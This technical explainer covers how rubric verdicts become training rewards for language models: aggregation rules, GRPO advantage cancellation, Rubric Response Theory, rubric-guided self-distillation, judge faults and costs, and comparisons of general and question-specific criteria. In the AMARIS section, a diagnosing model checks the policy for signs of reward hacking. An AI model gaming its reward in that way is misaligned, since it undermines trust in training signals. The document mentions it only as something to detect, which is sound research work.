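A rubric changes a policy only through the numbers the judge returns and how the training code uses them. In the worked example, the answer recommends 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate instead of about 150. The judge can give a verdict on each of the rubric's seven criteria or a single score for the whole answer.

### A verdict per criterion or a single score

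Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for the weighted sum of separate verdicts, which gave the 780 mEq answer a reward of 0.32. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the question, the answer and all the criteria with their category labels, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. The program only rescales this number to between 0 and 1.

Implicit aggregation gave the best overall results in Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science experiments. HealthBench adds up points for separate criteria, so the advantage did not come from copying the test's scoring rule. A judge that sees the whole rubric can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying, whereas the weighted sum deducts only part of the credit, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers found that fixed weights offer more control but can be brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice of method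 to developers.

A single score is harder to check. If the 780 mEq answer gets a 6, the score doesn't show which criteria it lost four points on. The scale is also coarse. With only ten possible scores, some of the sixteen answers must tie, whereas the weights of the seven bicarbonate criteria allow 34 different totals.

The main practical advantage of implicit aggregation is that it needs fewer judge calls. Sixteen answers to the bicarbonate question take 16 calls instead of 112. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains the policy and the rubric generator together, uses implicit aggregation for this reason. A compromise is to ask for all seven verdicts on an answer in one call and add them up with a program. This also takes 16 calls and keeps the separate verdicts, but the verdict on one criterion may then influence the verdict on the next.

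The choice of aggregation rule also complicates an earlier comparison. Gunjal and colleagues scored their fixed list of four general criteria by explicit aggregation, but their best question-specific run used a different rule. Its advantage over the fixed list therefore reflects a change of rule as well as a change of criteria. A fairer comparison is between the fixed list and the question-specific run that also used explicit aggregation.

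A further experiment varied the judge that supplied the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 26.7% when the judge had the rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. The rubric therefore made the small judge almost as useful as GPT-4o-mini, but it made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

### How much the criterion weights matter

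Gunjal and colleagues found that keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. In the same experiment, removing the category labels from the full rubrics gave a score of 38.8%.

The gain from removing the labels is probably noise, since two apparently identical runs differed by 1.3 points, but it suggests that the labels contributed little. A judge given the whole rubric can infer without them that a dose matters more than an optional remark. The loss from keeping only the essential criteria is somewhat larger than the noise, so having enough criteria seems to matter more than weighting them well.

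One reason may be tied rewards. In the medical dataset, 31% of criteria are essential, or about 2.4 per question. With a plain sum, two equally weighted criteria can produce only three different rewards, and three criteria only four, so many of the 16 answers would get the same reward even if they differed in quality.

### From the reward to the policy's parameters

In the group of four answers from the worked example, the 780 mEq answer had an advantage of about −0.5. At the start of an update, before any limits on its size apply, GRPO changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

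$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here π_θ is the policy, x is the question, |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and y_{i,t} is its token at position t. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction that makes a token more likely. The advantage A_i sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if A_i is negative.

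Suppose the policy gave the token "780" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the dose. The policy computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each possible token. The update changes the raw score of "780" by −0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.2 and raises the scores of all other tokens by 0.2 in total. Both amounts are then divided by the answer's length and multiplied by the learning rate.

The same advantage of −0.5 applies to the correct formula earlier in the answer. But if the best answer in the group, with a reward of 0.87, also uses that formula, its advantage of 1.5 pushes the policy toward it. The policy learns which parts of an answer are good only through many such comparisons. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes the advantages as coefficients that set each answer's relative weight in the update, whose direction also depends on the answers themselves. If no answer in the group recommends 150 mEq,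 the judge's verdicts can push the policy away from 780 but can't reinforce the right dose.

### What the group comparison cancels

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, so part of every rubric score disappears before the update. To see which part, let c_ij be 1 if answer i meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, let p_j be the share of the group that meets criterion j, and let W be the total weight. The reward is r_i = Σ w_j c_ij / W and the group's mean is Σ w_j p_j / W. Subtracting one from the other gives a formula that also appears in *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general agents:

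$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j} w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)$$

If every answer meets criterion j, c_ij and p_j are both 1, and if every answer fails it, both are 0. In either case, c_ij − p_j is 0, so the criterion adds nothing for any answer. It doesn't affect the standard deviation either, which depends only on these differences. Deleting the criterion would therefore leave every advantage unchanged, as long as GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

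A constant added to every reward cancels in the same way. If each r_i becomes r_i + b, the mean also rises by b, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation stay the same. A developer can therefore write a pitfall criterion to subtract 0.9 from an answer that makes a mistake or to add 0.9 to an answer that avoids it. The second version scores every answer exactly 0.9 higher, so GRPO treats the two identically, provided the judge applies both wordings equally well.

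If every answer in a group receives the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion has no effect on their ranking under a plain sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that, across four datasets and three policies, such criteria made up 52% to 81% of the total.

The criteria that remain may not be the important ones. Suppose all 16 answers to the bicarbonate question recommend the right dose, half mention that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis, and the verdicts on every other criterion are unanimous. The optional criterion about the base deficit, with a weight of only 0.3, then determines the whole update. Answers that meet it have an advantage of 1 and the others have −1. Its low weight makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026)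 distinguishes more generally between the importance people assign to a criterion and its current usefulness for training.

This has a direct consequence for broad principles. The spread that a criterion adds to the rewards in a group is proportional to

$$w_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

which is largest when half the answers meet the criterion. A capable policy probably writes polite and clear answers nearly every time, so principles that require politeness and clarity rarely separate them. A criterion that asks for a dose of about 150 mEq is more likely to divide the group. But the formula depends on the pass rate, not on how many questions the criterion applies to. A demanding general principle can split a group, and a specific criterion that no answer meets is as useless as a general one that every answer meets.

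A principle with a high pass rate can still protect against a decline. If training for other criteria makes one answer in 16 rude, a politeness criterion starts to count again and gives that answer a strongly negative contribution. This protection depends on an accurate judge, since a mistaken verdict cannot be distinguished from a correct one. It also requires 16 verdicts per question, even when every answer passes.

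Several methods try to recover the lost signal:

- *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes discarding questions with fewer than four criteria, because short rubrics tend to give every answer a similar reward.
- In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a model compares two answers and adds a criterion if the existing rubric misses every visible failure and doesn't separate them.
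- *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails. Around step 110 of training, the policy's score was about 0.75 with this change and 0.70 without it.
- Tyagi and colleagues raise the weights of criteria on which the current answers differ, but keep the human weights for evaluating the trained policy.

Giving more weight to criteria on which answers in a group receive different verdicts is risky. The verdicts may differ because some answers are better, or because the criterion is vague and the judge's verdicts are close to random. A method that uses only one group's verdicts can't distinguish these cases.

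### Vetoes and comparisons

One alternative to the weighted sum is a veto, like the red lines in OpenRS. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer over the length limit a reward of 0, however well it meets the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead applies a gate to each criterion, giving credit only if the answer both contains the relevant content and supports it.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains coding agents, gives every attempt that passes a software test a higher reward than every attempt that fails, with a fixed minimum gap between them. The rubric score only ranks attempts with the same test result. If all attempts in a group fail, the test result doesn't affect their relative rewards, but the rubric score still separates those that made more progress from those that made less. A veto that sets the reward of every failed attempt to 0 would give GRPO no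 training signal from such a group.

Limits on the reward can lose information in the same way. Some systems subtract points for negative criteria and raise any total below 0 to 0, so an answer with a raw total of −2 ties with one at −9. The limit also stops the two wordings of a pitfall criterion from being equivalent, because it applies to one sum and not the other.

OpenRS compares answers in pairs. A quality that both answers share adds nothing to the score in a pairwise comparison, just as subtracting the mean cancels what a group of answers has in common. Pairwise comparison can also favor the answer that explains a risk more clearly when both would meet a yes-or-no criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses comparisons to find new criteria but computes each answer's reward independently.

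### Verdicts as test items

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). It borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from responses to questions of differing difficulty. RRT treats each criterion as a test question and each answer from the policy as a student.

Every answer i has an unknown quality z_i. Criterion j has a difficulty b_j, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination a_j, which sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. The probability that answer i meets criterion j is

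$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method also starts from a normal prior for quality, with mean 0 and variance σ². The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together with the prior:

$$R_i = \arg\max_{z}\left[\sum_{j}\Big(c_{ij}\log P_{ij}(z) + (1-c_{ij})\log\big(1-P_{ij}(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

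A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the question and the criterion's text. After each training step, the researchers update this network with the latest verdicts, because a criterion that was hard at the start may become easy as the policy improves. The policy then trains with ordinary GRPO, using R_i as the reward.

Suppose two of the bicarbonate criteria have equal weights, with a_j = 1 for both and σ² = 1. Applying the formula has difficulty 0, and recommending about 150 mEq has difficulty 2. These values are invented, but the rewards follow from the reward formula.

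| Answer | Applies the formula | Recommends about 150 mEq | Plain sum | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Unmet | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| B | Unmet | Met | 0.5 | 0.62 |

A and B tie under a plain sum, but RRT ranks B higher because meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. Adding three criteria of difficulty 1 that every answer in the group meets doesn't break the tie under a plain sum, because they cancel. Under RRT, it reverses the order, giving A a reward of 1.40 and B 1.32. Both answers now look strong, and failing an easy criterion counts heavily against a strong answer. Criteria on which every answer gets the same verdict can therefore change the ranking under RRT, but not under a plain sum.

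In this example, RRT would give the same rewards even if the hard criterion concerned a trivial detail, because difficulty doesn't measure importance. RRT also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which may be reasonable for a set of medical facts but is less so for a rubric that rewards both brevity and detail. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several quality scores. The correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.38 to 0.48. Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, RRT can cause a full-sized update in error when it breaks a tie using a wrong difficulty estimate.

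The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with each reward and measured the share of rubric criteria that its answers met, averaged over four datasets. The share was 71.0% before training, 73.4% after GRPO with a plain sum and 75.1% with RRT, a gain of 1.7 points over the sum. The reweighting method from Tyagi and colleagues reached 74.3%, so reweighting the sum gives about half of that gain. RRT did especially well on criteria that the untrained policy often failed. But with two other policies, it scored about the same as the plain sum, 0.2 points lower on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7 points may partly reflect chance.

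The stronger argument for RRT may be that it saves judge requests and training time. Its estimates indicate which criteria would reveal most about the current answers, and the judge can skip the rest. With half the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. On the medical and science datasets, this cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24–29%.

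### Preference pairs, filtered data and written feedback

The same verdicts can train a policy without GRPO. A developer can score several answers to a question and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for direct preference optimization. The simplest version uses only the order of the two answers, so a criterion that both meet still has no effect. The checklist method RLCF learns from rankings in a similar way.

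Developers can also use rubrics to select answers for ordinary fine-tuning, as in RubricHub. If they keep every answer above a fixed score, adding 0.1 to every reward no longer cancels out but lets more answers through, and a lenient judge would admit weaker ones. Broad principles may be more useful here than in GRPO. A question with 16 rude answers gives GRPO no training signal about politeness, but a filter can reject all of them.

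The verdicts can also serve as written feedback for revising a prompt. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model review ten scientific papers and scored the reviews on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the average score was 0.47. Another model then read which criteria the reviews had failed, which a single overall score would not have shown, and rewrote the instruction. This raised the average to 0.85. Instructions written by experts scored 0.82, a difference within the margin of error.

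### Judge faults, remedies and cost

Autorubric is an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, and it includes remedies for five known faults in language model judges.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The judge favours an option because of its position in a list | Shuffle the options |
| The judge gives different verdicts on the same answer | Combine the votes of several judges |
| The judge's view of one quality affects its verdict on another | Use a separate call for each criterion |
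| The judge has to guess when the answer gives too little information | Allow a "cannot assess" verdict |
| Nobody can see why the judge reached a verdict | Require a short explanation |

The remedies don't help every judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models as judges on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations, each with six criteria. The default set-up shuffled the options and showed the judge three graded examples. The table gives each judge's accuracy in that set-up and the change in percentage points when the researchers removed a remedy.

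| Set-up | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| No graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| No shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Several remedies removed | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than any remedy. Running the same judge repeatedly and combining its votes improved Gemini by about a point at most and made GPT-5.4-nano worse. Each set-up ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

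A judge's leniency can matter less in GRPO than in evaluation. In an earlier run on all 100 conversations, Gemini's scores were too high by an average of 0.17. If a judge overrates every answer in a group by the same amount, the error cancels, because GRPO compares each answer with the group's average. Leniency still causes harm when it favours some answers over others, or when the judge passes every answer on a criterion that only half of them meet, because that criterion then no longer separates the answers.

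The "cannot assess" verdict can reward vague answers in training. By default, Autorubric leaves such a criterion out of the score, so the total weight is no longer the same for every answer. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria and fails the fourth scores 0.75. An answer that meets the same three but is too vague for the judge to assess the fourth scores 1.0. Autorubric also has a setting that counts "cannot assess" as a failure, which is safer for training.

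Judging costs vary widely. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on long research reports, at about 4 cents per verdict for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents for Gemini-3-Flash. They also ran a small training demonstration on shorter answers, which cost about $12 in total for 50 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter policy with Gemini as the judge. The policy's rubric score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, but they had chosen that checkpoint using the same prompts. When a different judge scored the policy, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

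### Training on a rubric without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. A model writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria on medical questions without the rubric and 78% with the rubric in its prompt. The method therefore trains one copy of the model, the student, to imitate a fixed copy, the teacher. The teacher sees the question and the rubric, while the student sees only the question.

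The student writes one answer. At each position in that answer, the teacher reads the question, the rubric and the text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, π_S the student, π_T the teacher and R the rubric. D is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, clipped to limit extreme values.

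Suppose the student is about to state the bicarbonate dose in its answer. It might give "780" a probability of 70%, while the teacher, which is given the criterion about 150 mEq, gives "780" 10% and strongly favours "150". Training then moves the student towards the right dose at that position. GRPO would have applied one advantage to the whole answer, and could have learned the right dose only if another answer contained it. In self-distillation, a criterion that no student answer meets doesn't cancel out, so it can still have an effect if the teacher can act on it.

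Rezaei and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on four Qwen models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for GRPO. The table shows the average gain over the original models in percentage points. RubricHub's held-out questions resemble the training data, while the other two tests come from other sources.

| Test | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | +7.1 | +8.8 |
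| HealthBench | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Medical average | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| RubricHub, science | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| ResearchQA | +6.1 | +6.3 |
| Science average | +4.5 | +4.9 |

The researchers treat the averages as a draw, since most results come from a single run. Within the medical average, self-distillation did better on questions like those in training, while GRPO did better on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. A better judge also changed the result for one policy. With gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-4o-mini, GRPO scored 39.2% on RubricHub's science questions, compared with 35.9% for self-distillation.

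Self-distillation's reduction in computation is clearer than any difference in quality between it and GRPO. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical questions and 1.6 million for the science questions, even though each call covered all the verdicts on an answer. Self-distillation needed none, and it used one answer per question at a time instead of 16. It still has to run the teacher over every answer, but the teacher is no larger than the policy.

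The teacher limits how much the student can learn. On RubricHub's medical questions, the student recovered only about 20% of the improvement the model shows when it reads the rubric. On the science questions, it recovered about 11%. When the teacher received a good answer written with the help of the rubric, instead of the rubric itself, the 7-billion-parameter student's peak medical score fell from 36.8% to 34.0%. This may be because any single answer leaves out some of the criteria.

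All these rubrics were question-specific. Rezaei and colleagues suggest testing whether self-distillation will work by measuring how much a model improves when it reads a rubric, which takes little compute. The same test would apply to general principles. If a model already writes clear and polite answers, telling the teacher to be clear and polite would hardly change its output probabilities, and the student would have little to imitate.

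## What each design covers and misses

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still produce a misleading reward, because the rubric may leave out something important or test something that doesn't matter. Coverage is the share of what matters in an answer to a given question that some criterion tests. Its counterpart is precision, the share of criteria that test something that matters. If M is the set of requirements that matter for a question and K is the set of criteria, then

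$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of requirements in } M \text{ that some criterion tests}}{|M|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of criteria in } K \text{ that test a requirement in } M}{|K|}$$

Suppose a physician decides that five things matter in an answer to the bicarbonate question: the formula, a first dose of about 150 mEq, the reason for giving only part of the full amount, the risks of correcting too fast, and a repeat blood test before the next dose. The seven criteria in the worked example test the first four, so their coverage is 80%. The reference answer doesn't include a repeat test, so a generator relying on it could easily miss that requirement. Two of the criteria, on interpreting the base deficit and on using the patient's blood values, test nothing on the physician's list, so precision is five out of seven, or 71%.

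General criteria are harder to assess in this way. A criterion such as "fully answers all essential parts of the question" nominally covers all five requirements, but the judge has to work out what the essential parts are. A judge that doesn't identify a repeat test as necessary won't check for one, so a general rubric can leave most requirements unchecked in practice.

For most questions, nobody has a complete list of what matters, so researchers use experts' rubrics as a stand-in, as Liu and Wang did for ReVeR. Training experiments are less direct because they compare policies trained with each design, so their results also depend on the judge, the aggregation rule and how well learning transfers between questions.

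### A general list that did worse than no rubric

In their comparison run, Gunjal and colleagues applied the same four criteria to every question. The response should contain correct information, answer all essential parts of the question in enough detail, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs with advice they can act on. For the 2026 conference version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report these scores:

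| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 7.7% | 31.7% |
| Four general criteria, summed | 12.5% | 31.7% |
| Question-specific criteria, summed | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 25.5% | 34.8% |
| Judge's overall score, with the reference answer | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| Judge's overall score, with question-specific criteria | 31.2% | 37.6% |

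Two runs summed separate verdicts. The one with the general list scored 17.2 points lower on HealthBench and 5.2 points lower on GPQA-Diamond than the one with question-specific rubrics. Switching the question-specific rubrics to an overall score added only another 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the aggregation rule explains little of the gap.

Gunjal and colleagues attribute the gap to poor coverage, arguing that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes that answers to it often contain. But the policy trained with four sensible generic criteria did half as well on HealthBench as the one trained on scores from a judge without a rubric. Poor coverage can't explain that difference, because the judge without a rubric had no question-specific criteria either.

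The scoring may be part of the reason. Four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five rewards, while the judge without a rubric could give ten. If the judge found most answers correct, complete and helpful, conciseness would have determined many of the updates. A shorter medical answer is likely to meet fewer of HealthBench's criteria. A run in which the judge read the same four criteria and gave an overall score from 1 to 10 would help test this explanation.

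The last three rows of the table also help separate the value of the reference answer from that of the criteria. Showing the judge the reference answer raised the HealthBench score from 25.5% to 28.9%. Using criteria derived from reference answers instead raised it to 31.2%, so more than half of that gain was available without any criteria. The experiment is good evidence against this particular list of general criteria, but much weaker evidence against general criteria overall.

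### General and specific criteria on the same questions

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the reward. They used ARES, which writes questions and rubrics from documents. Their general rubric applied the same criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, to every question.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General rubric | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, multiple choice | 49.00 | 49.36 |
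| GSM8K | School mathematics | 86.05 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 34.76 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 61.90 | 63.16 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 45.97 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 39.19 | 38.24 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 45.66 | 54.88 |
| Average of all seven | | 51.79 | 52.69 |
| Average without IFEval | | 52.81 | 52.32 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no reward was best on every benchmark and base their case for question-specific rubrics on the average. That case depends on IFEval, because the question-specific rubric leads by 0.9 points with it and trails by 0.5 without it. On the six benchmarks other than IFEval, the other two rewards, a judge's overall score and similarity to the reference answer, average 52.1 and 52.2, and all four rewards are within about 0.7 points of one another. On those six, the choice of reward affected which benchmarks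 the policy did well on more than it affected the average score.

Coverage can explain the IFEval result. One IFEval prompt might ask for at least 300 words and no commas, and another for a title and exactly three sections. A rubric that scores accuracy, completeness and clarity doesn't cover commas, so a fluent answer full of them could earn full marks. A question-specific rubric can include a criterion for each constraint. The nine-point lead is also too large to attribute to sampling error, since a score on about 540 prompts has a standard error of roughly two points. The leads on mathematics and programming are much less certain. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so each score has a standard error of about one point, which is as large as the gap between the two rubrics.

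On HealthBench, training with the general rubric scored 4.5 points higher than training with question-specific criteria, even though HealthBench's own criteria are question-specific. Li and colleagues suggest that broad qualities are enough for some kinds of evaluation.

Another possible reason is that the training questions differ from the test questions. The ARES criterion on the virus HSV-1 teaches the policy to name that virus when the same question comes up, but this doesn't help in a conversation about chest pain. A completeness criterion applies to all 100,000 or so questions, so it could teach the policy to cover causes, risks and warning signs for any illness, which physicians often want. If so, a criterion can be essential for grading one answer and still teach the policy little it can use on other questions. The advantage on IFEval fits this explanation, because the policy could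 have learned a general habit of checking what each question asks for.

The two experiments had opposite results on HealthBench, where the general list lost by 17 points in one and won by 4.5 in the other. Gunjal's general list rewarded conciseness, which may have worked against completeness, while the examples that Li and colleagues give from theirs don't mention conciseness. Gunjal's judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the reward formula in ARES allows any score from 0 to 1 on each criterion, which would separate answers that all deserve partial credit. The policies, judges and training questions also differed. A developer can't infer from either result how a different general list would perform.

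### A shared rubric that changes during training

Both experiments kept the general criteria fixed throughout training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe a system that revises rubrics as the policy changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing. One version of the system uses a single rubric for all questions in a training set, and the other uses a separate rubric for each question.

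The revision process has five steps:

1. A model scores each answer with the current rubric and then writes a diagnosis. It looks for signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and skills that the policy should learn next.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, combines the diagnoses into a summary of what the policy is doing, where it fails and which criterion is weakest.
3. The system searches a stored record of the training run. It retrieves the last four summaries and any older notes that match ten search queries about the current problems.
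4. GPT-5.1 edits the rubric. It can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. It may try to stop a bad habit, raise a standard that the policy already meets, or leave the rubric largely alone.
5. The new rubric scores later answers, and a record of the edit goes into storage so that later revisions can take account of it.

The diagnosing model's input may also include reference answers. The shared criteria apply to many questions, but their content therefore comes partly from sample and reference answers, as well as from general ideas of quality.

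The table gives the results for both versions. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Shared rubric | One rubric per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.1 ± 0.95 | 41.6 ± 0.39 |
| HealthBench | 35.6 ± 1.18 | 36.0 ± 1.06 |
| IFEval | 81.5 ± 0.38 | 81.9 ± 0.44 |
| InFoBench | 86.6 ± 0.26 | 87.0 ± 0.23 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 36.4 ± 0.58 | 37.2 ± 0.66 |
| WritingBench | 60.4 ± 0.97 | 59.8 ± 0.80 |
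| Creative Writing v3 | 41.7 ± 1.08 | 42.3 ± 1.48 |

The question-specific version leads on six of the seven benchmarks, but never by more than 0.8 points. The standard deviations don't show whether these leads would recur in another training run, because Wu and colleagues calculated the deviations by testing each trained model five times. Repeated tests capture only the randomness in the model's answers and in their grading. A second training run could produce a better or worse policy, because the model would generate different answers during training and the system would edit the rubrics differently.

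Nobody measured run-to-run variation here, but every gap in the table is smaller than the 1.3-point difference between Gunjal's two apparently identical runs. Leading on six of the seven benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the seven results come from four pairs of training runs. The three instruction-following tests share one pair, and the two writing tests share another.

The two versions also differed in their starting rubrics and in how often the system could revise them. The shared rubric started with criteria that the system wrote after seeing the first batch of answers, whereas the question-specific version started with the rubrics supplied with each dataset, which were probably better. The system could revise the shared rubric at every one of up to 400 training steps, but it could revise a question's own rubric only when that question came up again. With at most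 256 questions per step, each of the roughly 20,000 medical questions would come up about five times at most. A shared rubric can evidently keep pace if the system revises it often, but the near tie doesn't prove that scope is unimportant.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much the revisions contributed. All four runs in this table used a shared rubric.

| Shared rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFEval | WritingBench |
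|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never revised | 38.9 | 33.7 | 80.6 | 57.1 |
| Revised without the stored record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 80.7 | 57.4 |
| Final version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 81.3 | 59.9 |
| Revised throughout | 41.2 | 35.5 | 81.6 | 60.3 |

Using the final criteria from the start produced nearly all of the improvement, so their content seems to matter more than changing them during training. Good general criteria exist for these domains, but finding them took a full training run and 2.7 million tokens of analysis at each step.

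Even the policy trained with the unrevised shared rubric scored 33.7% on HealthBench, higher than the 31.2% that Wu and colleagues list for Gunjal's best question-specific run. The comparison isn't controlled, because the 31.2% matches the figure in Gunjal's own paper and so probably comes from a policy with a different starting point and a different judge. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Gunjal's conclusion that effective training requires criteria written for each question.

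### Criteria that outlast one question

General criteria may have a clearer advantage when every question calls for the same skill. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which answer a question by running several web searches and combining what they find. Most of the reward came from the overlap between the agent's final answer and the known answer, and a rubric added a small bonus for how well the agent searched.

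ARBOR finds its criteria by comparing attempts at the same question. A language model looks at the most accurate attempt, the runner-up and the least accurate one, and drafts criteria that describe what the better searches did differently. The system keeps a draft only if it separates the attempts and doesn't favour the less accurate ones. After the system has collected eight drafts, the model rewrites the recurring patterns as general criteria. The system stores up to six of these and applies two at a time. It drops any criterion that stops separating attempts or starts to favour wrong answers.

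In one case, three drafts from different questions all included the advice to identify exactly which person or thing the question meant before searching for details. The model merged similar drafts into one criterion, which the system used on 101 groups of attempts. None of the five most-used criteria mentions a fact from a particular question.

Liu and colleagues compared these reusable criteria with two kinds of question-specific criteria. One kind came from the same comparisons between attempts. The other came from the question and its known answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions that require several searches.

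| Policy size (parameters) | No rubric | Single-use, from the known answer | Single-use, from attempts | Reusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.6% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| 8 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 56.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |

Reusable criteria did best at all three sizes, beating single-use criteria from attempts by 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points. The 1.0-point gap could easily be chance, because the tests contain only 725 questions in total and each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues tested each policy five times, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions.

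The reusable and single-use criteria differed in more than reuse. The reusable ones had passed the checks on drafts, gone through a merging step and could still be removed, while each single-use criterion scored its own group and was then discarded. The system also can't draft a criterion by comparing attempts when all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, because none is better than the others. This was true of about 40% of groups.

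A criterion from an earlier question can still score these groups. With the reusable criteria, the share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward fell from 41–48% to 23–33%, so GRPO could learn from more questions. This is a benefit of having criteria ready in advance, but it doesn't show that general wording would judge any one search better than specific wording.

The criteria based on known answers did worst of the three, and with the largest policy they lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. The rubric generator had no attempts to work from, so its criteria were not based on observed search errors. Some of them probably repeated what the main reward measured. What a rubric needs to cover depends on the rest of the reward. If an automatic check tests the final answer, the rubric only needs to cover the search, and good searching is much the same from one question to the next.

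### Choosing from a shared list

*Health-SCORE* (2026) uses a reusable set of general medical criteria and selects the relevant ones for each conversation. On HealthBench, policies trained this way did better than those trained with fixed dimensions of quality or with model-generated rubrics for each question, and were competitive with those trained on rubrics written by physicians. The method also did best on CSEDB, a medical benchmark with different data, tasks and grading criteria, at both model sizes tested.

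Selection improves precision, because a criterion about emergency symptoms no longer affects the score of an answer about vaccination schedules. It can't improve the set's coverage, so if no criterion in the set mentions a first dose of 150 mEq, selection can't add one. The good results suggest that health conversations share many requirements, which would also help explain why a general rubric did well on HealthBench in the ARES experiment.

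Criteria written for a specific question can still be the wrong ones, as the generated rubrics in the Health-SCORE comparison show. A model that writes a new rubric for each question can misjudge what matters every time. With a reusable set, people can check each criterion once and rely on it many times.

### Specific criteria that test the wrong thing

Results on RubricBench, the benchmark of expert rubrics that Liu and Wang used to test ReVeR, suggest how much such mistakes can reduce accuracy. People judging answers were 92% accurate with rubrics written by humans, but only 61% accurate with rubrics generated by models. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50%.

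People applied both kinds of rubric, so a careless model judge can't explain the 31-point drop. A drop that large suggests that the generated criteria often directed people's attention to the wrong things, though some of it may exist because human rubric writers and the people who labelled the better answers had similar ideas of quality.

Low coverage and low precision cause different grading errors. Suppose a better answer meets three genuine requirements and a worse one meets only two of them. If the rubric omits the requirement that separates them, the two answers tie. If it includes that requirement but adds an invented one that only the worse answer meets, they tie at three criteria each. With two such invented requirements, the worse answer wins four to three.

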